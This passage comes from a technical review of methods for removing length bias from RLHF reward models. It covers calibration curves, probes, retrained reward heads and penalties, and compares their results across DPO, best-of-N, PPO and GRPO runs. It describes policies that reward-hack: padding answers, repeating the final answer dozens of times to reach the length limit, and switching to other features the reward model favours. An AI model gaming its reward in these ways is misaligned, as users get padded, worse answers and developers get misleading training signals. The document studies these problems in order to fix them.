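A single curve fitted across all prompts can be wrong for individual prompts. If extra length raises the score by 0.002 per token on one prompt and lowers it by 0.002 on another, the shared slope is zero and neither prompt gets a correction. With 64 answers per prompt, developers could fit a separate slope for each prompt. But that would also remove any real link between length and quality on that prompt, such as when a remark about altitude makes an answer longer and more useful to the cook in La Paz.

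### Holding correctness or formatting fixed

Developers can separate quality from length more directly when a program can check answers. Suppose correct answers average 400 tokens, with a mean score of 0.8, and wrong ones average 800 tokens, with a mean score of 0.3. A line through those two points falls by 0.00125 per token, and subtracting it would erase the gap in mean score between correct and wrong answers.

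*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) avoids this in experiments that use a critic's score as the reward. The critic's raw scores tend to be higher for shorter answers, among both correct and wrong ones. A policy trained on the raw scores shortened its responses by 73% within 100 steps, and its validation score fell by 17 points. The paper therefore estimates the length trend separately for correct and wrong answers, so that subtracting it preserves the score gap between them.

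The correction removed only part of the score's dependence on length. The correlation between score and length went from −0.58 to −0.26 among correct answers and from −0.32 to +0.22 among wrong ones. One would expect this if length affects the two groups differently, since no single function of length can remove the dependence in both. In training, the policy's responses grew or shrank according to the remaining length dependence.

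Other features that correlate with length cause a similar problem. Suppose a reward model adds 0.3 points for each bulleted list and nothing for length, and answers contain one list per 500 characters on average. A fit on length alone gives 0.0006 points per character. Subtracting this fitted effect penalizes long answers without lists, while an answer with extra lists keeps its advantage over others of the same length.

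Lamparth and colleagues define the dependence on length as the coefficient of length in a regression that also includes the other features. That coefficient would be zero here. Huang and colleagues extend LOWESS to two variables, such as length and the number of Markdown elements, by putting both on a common scale and measuring the distance between responses in both at once.

### Corrections that reach inside the reward model

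Three related methods also estimate a bias, but they remove it by changing the reward model or its internal computation instead of adjusting the model's output scores.

In **FiMi-RM**, Zhao and colleagues first train an ordinary reward model and let it acquire a length bias. They then train a small neural network to predict the reward from length alone, maximizing the correlation between its prediction and the actual reward. The network receives the length as 32 numbers, computed from sines and cosines of different frequencies, so it can fit a curve of almost any shape.

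In the last stage, the two models take turns, switching every eight steps. The reward model trains on

Bradley-Terry loss + |correlation between its scores and the network's predictions|

while the small network keeps relearning whatever dependence on length remains. Retraining can change how the reward model judges content, which subtracting a curve can't do.

The correlation is computed across all responses in a batch, which come from different prompts. So the reward model could in principle lower it by raising or lowering the rewards for all responses to a prompt together, as in the example where a pooled slope of zero hid a real bias. But the method made accuracy more even between pairs where the longer answer was better and pairs where the shorter one was, so it must have removed some bias within prompts too.

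**Prompt bias calibration** deals with the arbitrary constant for each prompt. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a reward model tends to attach this constant to the typical format of the answers as well as to the prompt. If prompts for technical articles have high scores, anything written like a technical article may score well, even when the user asked for something else. In one of their examples, the user wants an advertising phrase about healthy eating, and an ordinary reward model scored a technical article (−3.01) above an advertisement (−3.15).

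Their method adds a second output to the reward model, which reads only the prompt and predicts the average score C of its answers. Training adds this term to the Bradley-Terry loss:

η · [(r_chosen − C)² + (r_rejected − C)²]

with η = 0.05 in the main experiments. The reward for reinforcement learning is then r − C. After this training, the advertisement scored −4.19 and the article −5.76.

Subtracting C can't change the ranking of answers to the same prompt, so the new order must come from the extra training term. As a side effect, that term discourages large gaps between the scores of good and bad answers, because it equals η · m²/2 when the two scores differ by m and C lies midway between them. Wang and colleagues report that stronger versions of the term lower the reward model's accuracy.

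They also combine the method with ODIN, whose reward model has separate outputs for quality and length and discourages correlation between the quality output and length. The combined version first subtracts the predicted average for the prompt from the quality output. If that prediction is accurate, differences between prompts no longer contribute to the covariance with length, much as in a within-prompt fit.

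**Linear probes** remove a direction from the reward model's internal state. Fein and colleagues record that state, a long list of numbers h, just before the model turns it into a score. They do this for padded and concise versions of the same correct answers, and subtract the average state for the concise answers from the average for the padded ones. Scaled to length 1, this difference is the direction p. They then remove it from the state of any new response:

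h′ = h − κ · (p · h) · p

Here κ is the strength, which was 1 in the length experiments, and p · h measures how strongly the state points in the padding direction. If the score is a weighted sum of the state with weights w, the new score is

r′ = r − κ · (p · h) · (p · w)

This has the same form as a length correction, but p · h replaces the number of tokens. If p · h is 3 and p · w is 0.2, the response loses 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 points. If the reward model penalizes padding, p · w is negative, so the same operation raises the scores of padded answers.

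Each comparison uses answers to the same question, so the prompt's constant largely cancels, but the direction still depends on the choice of examples. The mathematics pairs hold correctness fixed, so their direction mostly reflects padding. For open-ended prompts, Fein and colleagues compared the two longest and two shortest of 64 sampled answers to each prompt. Longer answers to such prompts may also contain more useful detail, which the direction would then include.

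A single direction may not capture everything about length either. In a separate test, they trained a linear classifier to distinguish padded from concise answers using the model's internal state, removed the direction it found, and trained a second one. On Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest Skywork model they tested, the second classifier still ranked a padded answer above a concise one 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

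## What calibration achieved in tests

Huang and colleagues used calibration to pick the better of two answers on a benchmark, to rank language models, and to label preference pairs for DPO. It improved the results in all three tests, although they never tuned its settings to a particular reward model. In 2026, Lamparth and colleagues applied the same method to mostly newer reward models, and it often made the scores of answers to the same prompt depend more on length.

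### Picking the better answer on RewardBench

A reward model's score on RewardBench is its average accuracy on four subsets: Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. Huang and colleagues took 33 ordinary reward models from the benchmark's public leaderboard in August 2024. They used LOWESS to calibrate each model's scores for all 5,970 answers, then ranked the answers in each pair again.

Calibration raised the average score by 2.93 points, or by 3.11 when it followed a penalty of 0.001 per character. With calibration alone, five of the 33 models got worse, but none by more than about a point. The average absolute rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02. The gain hardly depended on the bandwidth, and a few hundred scored answers were enough to fit a useful curve.

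The simpler version, which averages scores over nearby lengths, was riskier. It lowered the benchmark score from 71.5 to 49.9, about the same as random guessing, when applied to the implicit reward of one DPO-trained model, Qwen1.5-72B-Chat.

The RewardBench gain needs to be interpreted carefully because the benchmark favors short answers. The shorter answer is the correct choice 60% of the time overall and 90% of the time on Chat Hard. A reward model biased towards long answers therefore scores lower, and removing that bias raises its score even if ordinary users would have preferred the longer answers. Chat Hard also makes up a quarter of the overall score, so a 12-point improvement on that subset alone would raise the overall score by three points.

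The same bias probably explains why the average gain peaked at γ = 1.4, where the corrected scores favour short answers, rather than at γ = 1.

Reward models with a stronger preference for length gained more from calibration. The correlation between length preference and gain was 0.47 on the whole benchmark and 0.76 on Chat Hard. This pattern would be expected if calibration removes a real bias, but also if the benchmark favors shorter answers.

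### Ranking 184 language models

For the AlpacaEval test, Huang and colleagues examined the ten highest-ranked reward models and kept the eight with a strong length bias. Each reward model scored the answers of 184 language models to 805 instructions. The researchers used the Bradley-Terry formula to convert the score gap between a model's answer and a GPT-4 baseline's answer into a win probability, then ranked the language models by their average win probability.

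Calibration generally brought these rankings closer to AlpacaEval's length-controlled ranking and to the ranking from Chatbot Arena votes. With one calibrated reward model, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, the rank correlations were 0.975 and 0.951, respectively. Calibration did about as well as AlpacaEval's own regression, which developers can't readily apply to training rewards because it requires knowing which model wrote each answer.

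Calibrated win rates also changed less when the same language model was told to be brief or detailed. They varied by 9.0% to 11.8% for all eight reward models, compared with 12.1% to 37.8% under the fixed penalty. The largest improvement was for Eurus-RM-7b, on which the fixed penalty had little effect.

The agreement with Chatbot Arena is more convincing evidence, because AlpacaEval's ranking already includes a similar length correction. But ranking language models is easier than ranking individual answers. Each model's position is based on an average over 805 prompts, so mistakes on individual prompts can cancel out. In training, the reward model has to compare several answers that one model wrote to the same prompt.

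### Training with DPO on calibrated labels

The training test used two language models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9b-it, and two reward models from the group with a strong length bias, FsfairX and GRM-llama3-8B-sftreg. Each language model generated five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts. The reward model scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt became a preference pair for DPO. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval after training on the original and the calibrated labels, with average answer length in characters in brackets.

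| Language model and reward model | Original labels | Calibrated labels |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, FsfairX | 41.8% (2,404) | 51.4% (1,867) |
| Llama, GRM | 41.0% (2,438) | 50.5% (1,858) |
| Gemma, FsfairX | 62.8% (2,365) | 69.5% (1,798) |
| Gemma, GRM | 63.2% (2,106) | 70.5% (1,780) |

The gains of about 7 to 10 points well exceed the sampling error for 805 prompts. They contrast with the 2023 experiments, in which a reward for length alone reproduced most of RLHF's improvement. Before DPO, Llama had a win rate of 23.9% with 1,967-character answers. DPO on calibrated labels more than doubled that win rate while making the answers slightly shorter. Gemma's answers grew from 1,521 characters to about 1,790, much less than with the original labels.

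A fixed penalty of 0.001 per character achieved most of this benefit without a fitted curve. Llama with GRM reached 48.4% and Gemma with FsfairX reached 67.5%, each about two points below calibration. A difference that small could be due to chance. The penalty happened to suit the scale of these two reward models.

Huang and colleagues also varied γ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. For Llama with FsfairX, the win rate rose and the answers shortened at every step. The other pairs were less regular. For example, Gemma's answers with FsfairX lengthened to 2,570 characters at γ = 0.4 before shortening. All four pairs had their highest win rate at γ = 1, the largest value tried, so a stronger correction might have done better.

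These runs used DPO, so they don't show how calibration would behave in online reinforcement learning. The reward model scored a fixed set of answers once, so the fitted curve couldn't go out of date, and DPO used only which answers scored best and worst, not the size of the gap between their scores.

### The 2026 test with best-of-N

Lamparth and colleagues tested calibration on the older DeBERTa reward model and four recent ones, three from the Skywork family and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2. A small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, wrote 64 answers to each prompt. The researchers fitted the curves on one set of prompts and tested them on 512 other prompts from AlpacaEval and 807 from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They used the original settings, with γ = 1.

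Calibration reduced the pooled correlation on AlpacaEval from 0.316 to 0.037. But the average size of the within-prompt correlation, the one that matters for best-of-N, rose from 0.103 to 0.116 on AlpacaEval and from 0.076 to 0.096 on GSM8K.

The table shows within-prompt correlations before and after calibration. The length-controlled win rate compares answers chosen with calibrated scores directly against those chosen with the original scores, so 50% is a tie.

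| Reward model | AlpacaEval correlation | AlpacaEval win rate | GSM8K correlation | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 → 0.048 | 50.4% | 0.297 → 0.015 | 32.8% → 32.3% |
| Llama-RM-RB2 | −0.061 → −0.099 | 48.7% | 0.030 → 0.146 | 71.5% → 67.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 → −0.065 | 50.1% | 0.022 → 0.112 | 68.3% → 68.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen3-8B | 0.065 → −0.138 | 48.2% | −0.005 → 0.134 | 71.9% → 71.3% |
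| Skywork-Qwen3-0.6B | 0.088 → −0.228 | 51.2% | −0.024 → 0.074 | 65.8% → 66.2% |

The win rate rose slightly for two reward models, fell slightly for two and stayed level for one. On AlpacaEval, all five correlations with length fell, so the pooled curves must have risen with length overall. For the four newer models, the curves were too steep for comparisons within a prompt, and all four models ended up favouring shorter answers.

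On GSM8K, the four newer models moved the other way and ended up favouring longer answers. Their pooled curves must therefore have fallen with length, probably because hard problems lead to both longer solutions and more mistakes. Long solutions would then score worse overall, even if length made no difference among solutions to the same problem, and calibration would wrongly raise their scores.

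Something similar may explain a poor result in another mathematics test. *CoLD* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applied calibration to a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, and used the calibrated scores to choose among 16 solutions per problem. Eight were ordinary samples and eight were longer versions made by repeating or rewording the steps. Calibration with locally weighted regression lowered accuracy on MATH500 for solutions from all three language models tested, from 44.8% to 39.0%, 37.0% to 29.6% and 30.4% to 23.5%. For two of the three, the chosen solutions also became longer. A fixed length penalty shortened the chosen solutions in all three cases and changed accuracy by at most 0.6 points. Zheng and colleagues were proposing a rival method, so they had less reason to make calibration perform well.

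### Why the results differ

Huang et al. and Lamparth et al. both fitted pooled curves, so the fitting method alone can't explain the difference. How a pooled curve compares with the bias within prompts probably matters more, and this depends on the reward model.

Suppose an older reward model's scores rise by 1 point per 1,000 characters within prompts, and the pooled curve rises by 1.2 points. Calibration leaves a within-prompt slope of −0.2, a fifth of the original size. Now suppose a newer model's scores rise by only 0.1 points within prompts, while differences between prompts make the pooled curve rise by 0.5. Calibration leaves a within-prompt slope of −0.4, four times the original size and in the opposite direction.

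DeBERTa, the oldest model in the 2026 test, fits this explanation. It had the strongest within-prompt correlations on both sets of prompts, and calibration removed most of them. The reward models in the DPO test also had a strong length bias, so they were probably more like DeBERTa than like the recent models. This is an inference, because Huang and colleagues didn't measure within-prompt correlations in their training data.

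The two sets of win rates are also on different scales. The DPO experiments trained a language model on tens of thousands of relabelled pairs and compared it with a fixed GPT-4 baseline. In the best-of-N test, calibration changes only which existing answer is selected, and the original and calibrated scores may select the same one on many prompts. The gains of 7 to 10 points in the DPO test and the changes of one or two points in the best-of-N test therefore conflict less than they appear to.

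Some of the results remain unexplained. Calibration removed most of DeBERTa's length dependence but raised its win rate to only 50.4%, while Fein and colleagues' linear probe, which removes a padding direction from the reward model's internal state, reached 54.4%. After calibration, the smallest Skywork model had the strongest bias against length on AlpacaEval but also the best win rate of the five models. With the probe, Llama-RM-RB2's win rate fell to 46.2% even though its within-prompt length correlation moved close to zero. Reducing the length correlation evidently doesn't guarantee better choices. Lamparth and colleagues add that the length-controlled win rate can itself shift when the chosen answers change in length.

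These tests also didn't vary γ. A weaker correction might have avoided the overshoot on AlpacaEval. On GSM8K, it would still have pushed the correlation the wrong way for Llama-RM-RB2 and Skywork-Llama-8B, which already slightly favoured longer answers. A decisive comparison would apply pooled and within-prompt curves to old and new reward models, using both DPO and best-of-N for each.

### Calibration inside PPO and GRPO

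No published PPO or GRPO run seems to have used this calibration on a reward model trained on preferences. Huang and colleagues chose DPO because their method needs a set of answers that the reward model has already scored. Zhao and colleagues also limited their tests to DPO and best-of-N, citing PPO's compute requirements and its sensitivity to settings.

The closest test is in *Unlocking the Critic*, which rewards mathematics solutions with a critic's score, corrected for the critic's bias against long solutions. The paper trains one model with PPO under four versions of the correction. It measures each version's strength as the spread of the correction within a group of eight responses, divided by the average score gap between correct and wrong responses.

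The table gives the change in response length and the accuracy on AIME 2026. The starting model scored 21.2% in the same tests.

| Correction strength | Training steps | Change in length | Best accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87 | −35.2% | 23.8% | 17.1% |
| 16% | 141 | −4.2% | 24.2% | 22.1% |
| 34% | 220 | +12.8% | 25.4% | 19.6% |
| 56% (full curve) | 257 | +33.6% | 29.2% | 16.2% |

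The policy learned to write shorter responses without a correction and longer ones with the full curve. In the full-curve run, accuracy rose to 29.2%, higher than the 25.0% peak of a run that used correctness labels, and then fell below its starting point. By the end, 97% of training responses hit the length limit, and a typical response stated its answer 68 times, up from about twice at the start. The researchers had fitted the curve only to finished responses, so it no longer matched what the policy was writing. The runs also had no KL penalty to limit this drift.

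A version with GRPO-style advantages behaved much the same way. At 56% strength, accuracy peaked at 28.3% and ended at 15.8%. More than 90% of responses were hitting the limit from step 150, compared with step 231 in the PPO run.

Training became stable when the researchers turned the corrected score into a pass or fail. Response length then stayed within 13% of its starting value for 310 steps, because a response that already passed gained nothing from a higher score. They set the passing threshold so that the pass rate matched the share of correct solutions in a labelled sample. Open-ended chat prompts usually have no correct answer, so this method can't usually set a threshold for them.

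## How the corrections compare in reinforcement learning runs

Papers that propose a length correction usually compare it with an uncorrected run and a few other corrections at their default settings. Those other corrections can do worse only because their default strength doesn't suit the reward model. A few studies ran several corrections on the same starting model and prompts, but these studies differ greatly in how much they tuned each correction.

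### Four corrections in the 2023 PPO runs

Singhal and colleagues tried four corrections on their three datasets: scaling (standardizing) the reward, applying the σ/N length penalty, strengthening the KL penalty (β = 0.12 instead of 0.04) and omitting overlong answers. They kept the base model, batch size and reward models the same throughout.

Singhal and colleagues tuned ordinary PPO and the corrections unevenly. They chose the settings for ordinary PPO based on reward and on judged quality, then added each correction to those settings. They report one setting for each correction, although they also tried other reference lengths and forms of the penalty. Values of β above 0.12 hindered convergence.

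Each cell in the table gives the average length in tokens, the reward, and the win rate against ordinary PPO. A dash marks a run where the reward did not rise.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 100 / −0.45 / 42% | 203 / 0.05 / 42% | 59 / 4.4 / 37% |
| Ordinary PPO | 230 / 0.25 / 50% | 257 / 0.74 / 50% | 94 / 5.50 / 50% |
| Reward scaling | 128 / −0.05 / 49% | 249 / 0.40 / 46% | 82 / 5.00 / 41% |
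| Length penalty | – | – | 72 / 5.20 / 44% |
| Stronger KL penalty | 120 / −0.06 / 45% | 250 / 0.30 / 45% | 97 / 5.20 / 43% |
| Omission | 127 / −0.13 / 48% | – | – |

In every successful run with a correction, answers were longer than the SFT model's and the reward was lower than with ordinary PPO. The corrections did best on WebGPT, where they removed about four fifths of the length that ordinary PPO added. The win rates for reward scaling and omission there were not significantly different from 50%, though the evaluation's 256-token cutoff probably hurt ordinary PPO. On Stack, the two successful corrections shortened answers by only seven or eight tokens, and their win rates were still significantly below 50%. On RLCD, tripling β made answers slightly longer than ordinary PPO's.

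The two corrections aimed at length failed in four of their six runs, while the two general restraints never failed. The length penalty's coefficient was probably large for these reward models, so the failures don't prove that length penalties are inherently unstable. The table also doesn't show how a length penalty with a well-chosen coefficient would compare with reward scaling or a stronger KL penalty.

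Singhal and colleagues also repeated their bucket analysis, which compares rewards at equal length, on the corrected runs. Length accounted for a similar share of the reward gain as in the uncorrected runs. With the corrections, the policy mostly changed in the same way as before, but less. They concluded that the main problem lay in the reward models.

Retraining the reward models gave more varied results. On Stack, a reward model trained on length-balanced pairs led to 148-token answers, well below the SFT model's 203, and these answers won 57% of comparisons with ordinary PPO. No correction to the score came close to that. But the same method produced no usable run on WebGPT, and on RLCD its answers won only 44% of comparisons.

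### Comparing whole frontiers

Suppose method A scores 58 with 210-token answers and method B scores 62 with 250-token answers. B may be better, or the judge may score B higher because its answers are longer. If A scores 64 at 250 tokens with a weaker penalty, A is the better method, but someone who compared a single run of each would have concluded the opposite.

*ODIN* compares many runs per method. It plots each run's score against its average response length and draws the Pareto frontier through the runs that no other run beats on both score and brevity. A method is better if its frontier is higher at the same length. Comparing at equal length largely cancels the judge's preference for longer responses, and using many runs prevents one badly chosen coefficient from determining the result.

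The score is

win score = 50 + 100 × (wins − losses) / comparisons

where the opponent is the starting model, Vicuna-7B, and GPT-4 judges 300 prompts with the answers in both orders. A policy with 120 wins, 90 losses and 90 ties scores 60.

For PPO, the search covered three learning rates, four values of β from 0.0025 to 0.02, three limits on update size, three sample batch sizes and three settings for reward clipping, which cuts off scores beyond ±c. A full grid has 324 combinations, although some runs at the lowest β were not finished. The search also covered four length penalty coefficients for PPO, from 0.00005 to 0.001 per token, and six for a second algorithm, ReMax, from 0.000001 to 0.001. ReMax replaces PPO's value model with the reward of the answer the policy gives when it always picks the most likely next token.

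The sweep gave few simple rules for tuning:

- A higher β limited length but also lowered the win score. With reward clipping, β made little difference.
- Without reward clipping, a tighter limit on PPO's updates raised the frontier by about 2.5 points. With clipping, the effect was irregular.
- Training on more samples from an older copy of the policy made answers longer, although *ODIN* had expected it to reduce reward hacking.
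- Reward clipping helped at some thresholds, but clipping ReMax's rewards at ±1 hindered learning.

The length penalty raised the frontier for both algorithms. A reward model with a separate quality head raised it further when reinforcement learning used only that head's output. The quality head's rank correlation with length (Kendall's τ) was 0.008, compared with 0.422 for the ordinary reward model, and its accuracy was only slightly lower (69.2% compared with 70.1%).

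The baselines in this comparison were unusually strong, since the ordinary reward model's runs included penalties and clipping and used a larger search. Even so, the quality head's frontier in the main plots was above the ordinary model's at every average length from 210 tokens up. Vicuna's own answers averaged 220 tokens. A separate plot compared the quality head directly with the penalty, using the same PPO or ReMax settings for both. The penalty still had more runs, because each setting was run with several values of α.

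That matters because the best of many noisy runs looks better than it is, and the more runs a method has, the larger this bias, which here favoured the baselines. With 300 prompts and a third of comparisons tied, a win score near 50 has a standard error of almost five points, so the 2.5-point effect of the update limit is also hard to trust on its own.

Eight college students also preferred policies trained with the quality head to those trained with the ordinary reward model and a length penalty. They compared policies of matched average length, at about 220, 238 and 265 tokens, on 60 prompts each. The preference held at all three lengths, and the margin grew with length.

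*ODIN* attributes the length penalty's weaker result to its linear form, which removes only linear dependence on length. This is plausible, but the paper does not test a nonlinear penalty on the ordinary reward model.

### A single fixed penalty beside retrained reward models

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, from December 2025, tests the length penalty much less thoroughly. It uses only one coefficient, 0.001, in PPO on two 8B Llama models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had already been trained on preferences, while OpenRLHF-Llama3-8B-SFT had not. Both were trained for one pass over 20,000 prompts.

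The other runs use different reward models. Skywork is a released model. PoE trains a small model to learn the bias while a larger one learns quality. ALBM adjusts the reward according to the prompt, and InfoRM compresses the reward model's internal representation. The paper's own method, DIR, adds a training loss that makes it harder to tell from that representation which of two answers is longer.

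The table gives average accuracy on nine benchmarks, including mathematics, coding and reading comprehension.

| | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | OpenRLHF-Llama3-8B-SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 62.83 | 55.68 |
| Skywork | 63.31 | 56.94 |
| Penalty of 0.001 | 61.36 | 56.54 |
| PoE | 63.14 | 57.85 |
| ALBM | 63.92 | 57.72 |
| InfoRM | 62.80 | 55.34 |
| DIR | 66.20 | 59.25 |

The penalty ranked last on the first model and fifth of seven on the second. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it lowered seven benchmark scores by an average of 5.7 points, including a drop from 83.9% to 76.0% in school mathematics. The other two scores rose by 12 and 15 points. Such large changes in both directions suggest that the policy began answering differently, perhaps because the penalty was too strong. A smaller coefficient might have avoided the losses.

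On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, DIR's lead also depends heavily on one test. DIR scored 23 points above the baseline on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. Without TriviaQA, its average gain shrinks from 3.4 points to 0.9. On the other model, the gain is spread more evenly across tests.

On Arena-Hard, the first model's answers averaged 679 tokens with DIR, 722 with ALBM and 754 for the baseline, but the text gives no length for the penalized run. Without it, readers can't tell whether the penalized policy lost to answers of the same length or lost because its own answers had become too short. The penalty is also missing from the AlpacaEval comparison, where DIR had a length-controlled win rate of 19.7% and the next best reward model, Skywork, had 13.2%.

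It's also unclear how much of DIR's advantage comes from removing length bias. The correlation between reward and length is 0.468 with DIR, only modestly below the 0.533 with ordinary training. But DIR doesn't take much more compute for developers who already have the preference data. Training the reward model on eight GPUs took 67 minutes instead of 50.

### Length penalties against KL penalties

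*The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared its own method, EPPO, with PPO with a length penalty, PPO with a KL penalty and several retrained reward models. EPPO penalizes changes in how much the policy's last layer reduces the size of the internal state. The experiments used four starting models of 7B or 8B parameters, and GPT-4 judged each pair of answers in both orders.

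All the published comparisons are with EPPO, but the other methods can be compared indirectly through their results against it. The table gives each method's share of points against EPPO, counting a tie as half a win and averaging over the four starting models. A score of 50 would mean the method matched EPPO.

| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | AlpacaFarm | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 23.4 | 23.9 | 29.4 | 17.0 |
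| PPO | 24.0 | 19.5 | 28.8 | 24.0 |
| PPO with length penalty | 28.5 | 36.9 | 33.3 | 36.3 |
| PPO with KL penalty | 33.3 | 39.4 | 38.0 | 32.4 |

The KL penalty and the length penalty both beat plain PPO in all 16 combinations of model and test set. The KL penalty did better in 11 of the 12 dialogue comparisons, and the length penalty did better in all four summarization comparisons. This makes sense because a summary should be short, while a dialogue policy can exploit a reward model in ways that have little to do with length. Miao and colleagues found that the length penalty made PPO more stable, but win rates still declined late in training. They attribute the decline to other behaviors, such as excessive caution.

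These results look more favourable to penalties than those in the 2023 table, probably because the baseline was weaker. Plain PPO here had no KL penalty and ended up no better than the SFT model on dialogue, so almost any restraint would have helped. Singhal and colleagues added their corrections to a run that already had a tuned KL penalty. Miao and colleagues checked several KL strengths, but the ranking of the two penalties could still change with a different length coefficient. Any length bias in the judge also affects its verdicts.

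In *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO against three 7B reward models, without a length penalty. They used recommended settings for *ODIN*. With an ordinary reward model, the average response length was 597 and the policy won 40.3% of comparisons with its starting model. With *ODIN*'s quality head, the average length was 336 and the win rate was 45.0%. Their own reward model, which also learns to recognize whether an answer obeys a length instruction, gave the shortest responses, at 277, and the highest win rate, at 49.3%, which is still fewer than half of the comparisons.

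### Against a length-only reward at equal length

No published study seems to show that a corrected reward beats a length-only reward when both produce answers of the same length. Singhal and colleagues provide the closest evidence, comparing policies trained on each kind of reward against ordinary PPO. The table pairs the length-only win rates from the first version of their paper with those of corrected runs that produced answers of similar length. Average token counts are in brackets.

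| | Length-only reward | Corrected runs |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 48% (118) | Stronger KL 45% (120), omission 48% (127), reward scaling 49% (128) |
| Stack | 43% (252) | Stronger KL 45% (250), reward scaling 46% (249) |
| RLCD | 48% (98) | Stronger KL 43% (97) |

The difference between two of these win rates has a standard error of about three points. None of the six corrected runs clearly beats the length-only reward, and on RLCD the length-only reward is five points ahead. The comparison is indirect and uses weak reward models. It also leaves out the length penalty, whose only successful run produced much shorter answers (72 tokens) than the length-only run on the same dataset.

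Later studies don't include a length-only run. Some show policies improving with little or no added length. In the chat experiments with GR³, for example, a large gain came with seven more tokens per answer. These results are encouraging but not conclusive, because length-only PPO on WebGPT won 56% of comparisons with the SFT model after adding 18 tokens. A modest gain at nearly equal length therefore doesn't prove that the reward model contributed anything.

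A direct test would add one more curve to *ODIN*'s plots. Researchers would train policies on the length-only reward with several target lengths and the same KL penalty, then compare them with corrected policies that reached the same average length. The comparison would have to use the lengths the policies reached rather than their targets, since length-only PPO can stop well short of its target. These runs would need no reward model, so they would be among the least compute-intensive in the study.

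### Which methods can be ranked

The most consistent result is that a retrained reward model with a separate quality head beats a linear penalty on an ordinary reward model. *ODIN* found this with many settings for each method. In Miao and colleagues' tests on Llama3-8B, the quality head did better against EPPO than the length penalty did on all four test sets, by roughly one to eight points. Zhao and colleagues found the same order without reinforcement learning, in best-of-8 and DPO tests on two models. The quality head had a higher length-controlled win rate in all four cases, by 0.2 to 2.2 points, though each of those gaps could be due to chance and the penalty shortened answers by only 3% to 12%. But neither Miao's group nor Zhao's had a stake in which method did better.

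Among corrections that do not change the reward model, the evidence supports only narrower rankings. Quality-dependent penalties did better than additive ones in the papers that proposed them, and QGLAS kept more of the quality gain than GR³ at matched compression. None of the studies above tested either method against a separate quality head. Calibration cannot be ranked yet, because its closest PPO test used a mathematics critic. Omission cannot be ranked yet either, because it has one successful run out of three with a learned reward model.

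Combining results across papers to fill these gaps would be unsafe. InfoRM, an earlier method by Miao and several of the same co-authors, did better than the length penalty on all four test sets in their Llama3-8B experiments, by 20 points on helpfulness. In the December 2025 comparison, it scored below the fixed penalty on one model and only 1.4 points above it on the other. The first paper measured chat preferences and the second measured benchmark accuracy. InfoRM was a baseline in both, but only the first paper's team had developed it.

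## When a correction goes too far

Over-correction means removing more of the reward's dependence on length than is due to bias, so that the policy drops text its readers need. One cause is a correction that is too strong, which can be fixed by weakening it. The other is that length carried real information about quality, in which case a correction of any strength does some harm.

### Sweeping the strength

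Lamparth and colleagues tell these cases apart by varying the strength. If g is the estimated number of points that the reward model adds per token, the corrected reward is

r_c(x, y) = r(x, y) − c · g · len(y)

The coefficient c sets how much of the estimated length bias is subtracted from the reward, from none at c = 0 to all of it at c = 1. Developers train policies at several values in between, with β fixed, and plot the true quality of the answers against c. If some intermediate value beats c = 0, the full correction was too strong. If quality is highest at c = 0, rescaling the correction will not help. For a penalty set by hand, the sweep runs from zero to the chosen α.

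Suppose answers average 300 tokens without a length correction and 100 with the full correction, and that length falls steadily as the correction gets stronger. Readers want 220 tokens for how-to answers and 320 for technical explanations. An answer that misses the desired length by 100 tokens loses one point, and the loss grows with the square of the distance.

| Strength c | 0 | 0.15 | 0.4 | 1 |
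|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens | 300 | 270 | 220 | 100 |
| Points lost, how-to answers | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.44 |
| Points lost, explanations | 0.04 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 4.84 |
| Average of both | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 3.14 |

The full correction harms how-to answers, but 40% strength is ideal for them. For explanations, every strength in the table is worse than no correction. The average improves slightly at c = 0.15, so someone who swept all prompts together would conclude only that the full correction was too strong and would miss the harm to explanations. Plotting a separate curve for each type of prompt is safer.

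An answer's length can help predict its quality even if readers don't care about length. In a simplified mathematical model that Lamparth and colleagues analyse, length adds nothing to quality, but the two have correlation ρ among the SFT model's answers. The correction then changes average quality by an amount proportional to −c · ρ / β. If the SFT model's longer answers tend to be better, any correction lowers average quality, because rewarding length was a crude way of rewarding quality. If they tend to be worse, the same correction to the same reward model raises average quality. Scores on a fixed test set are identical in both cases, so the sweep needs answers from optimized policies.

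Few published experiments test a range of penalty strengths. The R-DPO runs on Reddit summaries come close, testing two. At β = 0.05, the win rate was about 56% without a length penalty and about 45% and 44% with the two penalties. Park and colleagues called this difference insignificant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it is significant. The evidence is weak because each figure comes from a single training run and the GPT-4 judge may favour longer summaries.

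A third possible explanation for a drop in quality is what Lamparth and colleagues call bias substitution, in which the policy stops exploiting length and starts exploiting another feature that the reward model scores highly. They reserve "over-correction" for cases where no other such feature changes.

### A GRPO run in which accuracy fell

In the main example, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was trained with GRPO against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, with an ordinary per-token penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens and four random seeds for each value. Responses were capped at 256 tokens during training.

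The table gives averages, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets where the paper's main claims depend on them. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam. TriviaQA asks general-knowledge questions, and here the model had to give an answer and the probability that the answer was right. The last row is the chance that the model stated higher confidence in a correct answer than in a wrong one, so 0.5 would mean its confidence was uninformative.

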